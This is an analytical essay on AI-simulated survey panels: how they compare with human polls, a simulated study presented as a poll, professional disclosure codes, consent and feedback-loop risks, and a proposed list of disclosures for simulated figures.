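The strongest defence of simulated panels compares them with the human data that most clients buy. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports on a July 2026 paper in which researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University surveyed 7,755 people in the UK through seven sampling services and compared their answers with those of one simulated audience. According to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*, the simulated results fell within the range of the human ones, and the simulation company Electric Twin supported the research.

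The seven services were two opt-in panels, the paid-task site Prolific, two aggregators that combine several sources, and two samples recruited through Facebook and Instagram. None of them is a random sample of the public, and if their estimates vary widely, a simulation can easily fall within the range without being accurate. For example, if the seven services put support for a policy anywhere from 44% to 58%, a simulation that gives 57% is inside the range but could still be ten points from the truth. The study is still useful to a buyer who would otherwise use one of those services, because it suggests that switching to simulation may add no more error than switching supplier.

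Prolific, which sells access to human participants, ran its own test on 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes how the researchers tried to reproduce the participants' answers with no persona, with demographic personas, and with personas that included each person's interview transcript. They recommend simulation for exploratory work but not as a substitute for measurement. Each study's conclusion suits the company behind it, so neither should settle the matter.

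Naxion, a research consultancy, argues in *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents* that most published tests are misdirected because academics test personas they made themselves instead of commercial products. The criticism is fair, but academics do this because sellers rarely offer their products for independent testing.

### A simulation published as a poll

The maternal health study that Aaru simulated for Heartland Forward is an example from the top of the scale. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026), which later needed a note about Aaru, appeared on 19 March and reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) relayed the nonprofit's statement that 88% of Americans recognise maternal mortality as a serious issue, which presented the figure as a plain fact about Americans.

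The sponsor, Heartland Forward, disclosed the method in a press release, describing it as "large-scale simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", with oversamples in nine Southern states. But the wording suggests that somebody surveyed real adults. The oversamples also make the study seem more rigorous than it is, because extra personas don't reduce a model's bias.

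Heartland Forward also reports results for subgroups. It says that 51.1% of Black respondents are extremely concerned, compared with 28.8% of white respondents, and that 67.7% of rural respondents have had complications in pregnancy or childbirth or know someone close who has. Models often exaggerate differences between groups, so the 22-point racial gap may be real, inflated or mostly stereotype, and readers can't tell which from the published figures. Heartland Forward's president nevertheless concluded that "the public is ready for action". 50+1 found a second simulated "poll", from the Public Sentiment Institute, in the same month.

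Simulating survey responses is different from fabricating them. In August 2026 an organisation admitted that it had invented polls as a "short-term social experiment", after a news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had spread them. AAPOR condemned the fraud. A persona panel follows a procedure that outsiders can test if its builder describes it, but without that description readers can't tell a simulated poll from an invented one.

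### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026, three months after the Heartland Forward release. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and rules out the words "poll" and "survey" for data that AI created. Anyone who includes simulated answers in a study of public opinion must identify them. When releasing results, researchers must also state:

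- how they generated the simulated answers,
- how many human responses they have,
- what tasks AI performed and how people checked its work, and
- the limitations of the design, including those of the AI tools.

AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) lists a new duty to explain how artificial answers were created. The task force's report puts naming the model, its version, its settings and the prompts in a second tier of disclosures, which researchers are encouraged but not required to make. However, the task force urges journals to make these disclosures a condition of publication.

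The task force also wrote an example statement for a fully simulated study, which includes the sentence "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." This is true of the usual formula but too strong as a general rule, because a panel with a track record can have a margin based on its past errors. The statement also opens with a count of 500 synthetic responses, although the same report advises against publishing such counts because they reveal little about quality.

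The bigger weakness is that a researcher may answer "unknown". Rothschild and colleagues accept that users of a commercial tool often can't find out which model it runs on, and their advice is for researchers, not sellers. A client can therefore comply fully and still tell the reader almost nothing about how the figure was produced.

ESOMAR, a market research association, and the International Chamber of Commerce revised their code, the main international one, in June 2025. Under ICC/ESOMAR (2025), researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how far people oversaw the work. Published findings must disclose whether AI or synthetic data played a "significant role". The code doesn't define that phrase, and unlike AAPOR's it doesn't reserve the word "poll" for human data. It is mandatory for ESOMAR's members, and more than 60 associations endorse it (Daily Research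 News, *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul*, 2025). India's MRSI adopted it in December (MediaNews4U, *MRSI adopts ICC/ESOMAR 2025 Code to boost ethics, trust and transparency*, 2025).

The British Polling Council requires published political polls to name the client, because readers need to know whose interests lie behind a figure, as PoliticsHome explains. Published simulations should name theirs for the same reason. Research Live's *MRS Delphi Group releases synthetic data report* describes a report for Britain's Market Research Society which concludes that market researchers could benefit from synthetic data.

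Some organisations have stricter rules than the codes. Pew doesn't use AI to model public opinion. It does use AI to sort open-ended answers into categories, and Deane promises that a report's methodology section will describe any meaningful use of this kind. 50+1 excludes even hybrid polls, which mix interviews with simulated respondents, from its averages, whereas AAPOR allows them if the reader can see that not every participant was human. 50+1's rule makes sense for an aggregator that can't inspect every method, but it also excludes estimates that the pollster has properly corrected with a random human sample.

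### If the simulation were perfect

If persona panels became accurate enough, most objections to them would disappear, but the people whose answers they predict would still not have taken part. Courtney Kennedy, in Pew Research Center's Q&A, accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but replies that the point of polling is to ask real people. Polls let leaders know what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. 50+1 adds the view of the political scientist Sidney Verba, who valued polls because they give everyone an equal chance to take part.

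Verian argues that basing decisions on simulation damages three kinds of legitimacy: input, because the decisions don't reflect what citizens actually want; output, because they may serve some groups badly; and throughput, because nobody can see how the figures came about. Perfect accuracy would remove the output objection and full disclosure would remove the throughput objection, but the input objection would remain, in the form Kennedy gives it.

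Polls also let very few people speak. Only about 3% of those Pew approaches answer a given survey, and pollsters use weighting to account for the rest. Recht suggests that pollsters could probably predict elections from their models without interviews, though he wouldn't call the result a measurement. Still, a random sample gives nearly everyone a chance to be invited and to answer or decline, which people simulated from a census table don't have.

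Another reply is that polls don't give the public a voice to begin with. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in 1973 that polls impose the illusion that public opinion exists as the sum of individual opinions. A bill in France's Assemblée nationale quotes him in its case against the way people exploit polls. Respondents do have to choose from answers someone else wrote. But this objection applies at least as strongly to persona panels, which use the same questions and have no respondents who might hang up or object to a question.

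The objection is strongest for elections. Even a perfect forecast would not entitle the predicted winner to take office, because voters confer that right by voting. A poll confers no rights, so replacing one takes less away from people. The objection has almost no force when a company is choosing a toothpaste flavour, but it has a good deal when a government cites public support to defend a war, because the government is then claiming a kind of permission that only the public can give.

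Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor at Syracuse University, raised a related worry with Karpas. Political leaders help set what the public thinks about, so if they get their picture of public opinion from AI and repeat it to the public, people's sense of reality rests on something artificial.

### Simulations need new polls

Nobody could know that a persona panel was perfect, or remained so, without continuing to survey people. The panels also take their profiles, their weights and much of the model's information from human surveys. 50+1 warns of a feedback loop in which simulations rely on polls that rely on simulations, and real opinion gets lost.

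A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose support for a policy starts at 50% and falls by 2 points a year. Each year's published average combines accurate polls with simulations that repeat the previous year's published average.

| | Real support after five years | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| Polls only | 40% | 40% |
| Half simulations | 40% | 41.9% |
| 90% simulations | 40% | 47.4% |

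When half the data is simulated, the published figure is never more than 2 points behind the true one. When 90% is simulated, the gap keeps growing towards 18 points for as long as the decline lasts. Real simulations would be somewhat more accurate, since newer models learn from more than old polls. But every client who replaces a survey with a simulation removes some of the data that would keep other simulations accurate. If persona panels spread, public funders therefore have more reason to keep paying for large academic surveys, because the panels' sellers depend on those surveys and have little incentive to pay for them.

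### Consent to being simulated

A persona that a model infers from someone's posts describes a particular person, unlike one built from census tables. The model may then generate that person's answers to questions about topics they have never discussed in public, such as abortion or drug use. Someone who agrees to a website's terms, or even to an interview, has not obviously agreed to this.

ESOMAR's code has no rule written for personas of real people, but several of its general rules apply. Researchers need consent to collect personal data passively, by observing what people do. If they can't get it, they need some other legal ground and must remove identifying details as soon as possible. Anyone who reuses data collected for another purpose must check that the new use is compatible with the original one and respect requests to be left out. Researchers must also make sure that nobody can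 work out a person's identity, even with AI.

That last rule is hard to follow with life stories. Removing names and links, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues did with their Bluesky users, does little to protect the identity of someone whose story mentions an unusual job, a small town and a divorce. Drawing only broad traits from many people's posts would be safer, but it would lose the detail that makes such personas attractive.

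Storage is also difficult, because a persona bank is meant to answer new questions indefinitely, while ESOMAR's code lets researchers keep personal data only as long as the original purpose requires. They must then delete or anonymise the data. Panel members may also withdraw, and the builder should then delete their data where feasible. Deleting a text profile is easy, but removing one person's influence from a model trained on everyone's answers is much harder. A builder can avoid most of these problems by asking panel members for permission to simulate them, saying what kinds of question the simulation may answer, and setting a date for deletion.

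### What a published figure should disclose

The codes leave out some of what the evidence shows a reader needs. A fuller list for any simulated figure would include the following.

1. The word "simulated" beside the figure itself, with the names of those who paid for the study and ran it.
2. The model, its exact version, the dates on which it answered and whether it could search the web. An update can change the answers, and a model that reads polls may be repeating them.
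3. The prompts, including any instruction about "Don't know", and whether each persona gave one answer or percentages.
4. The source and date of the personas, which traits are real and which a model added, who is missing from the bank, and what permission the builder has to use people's data.
5. The number of people who answered this question, even if it is zero, and any human surveys that the builder used for training, weighting or correction.
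6. The panel's errors on comparable questions, with the worst as well as the average, the number of answer options, who chose the questions, and whether the builder fixed the estimates before seeing the human results.
7. The error for every subgroup whose figures appear. If nobody has measured it, the publisher should leave the subgroup out.

If a seller keeps an item secret, the publisher should say so in the list. AAPOR expects researchers to make a reasonable effort to present such information so that readers don't have to follow several links to find it. A news story that quotes the figure can meet the first item by adding one word.
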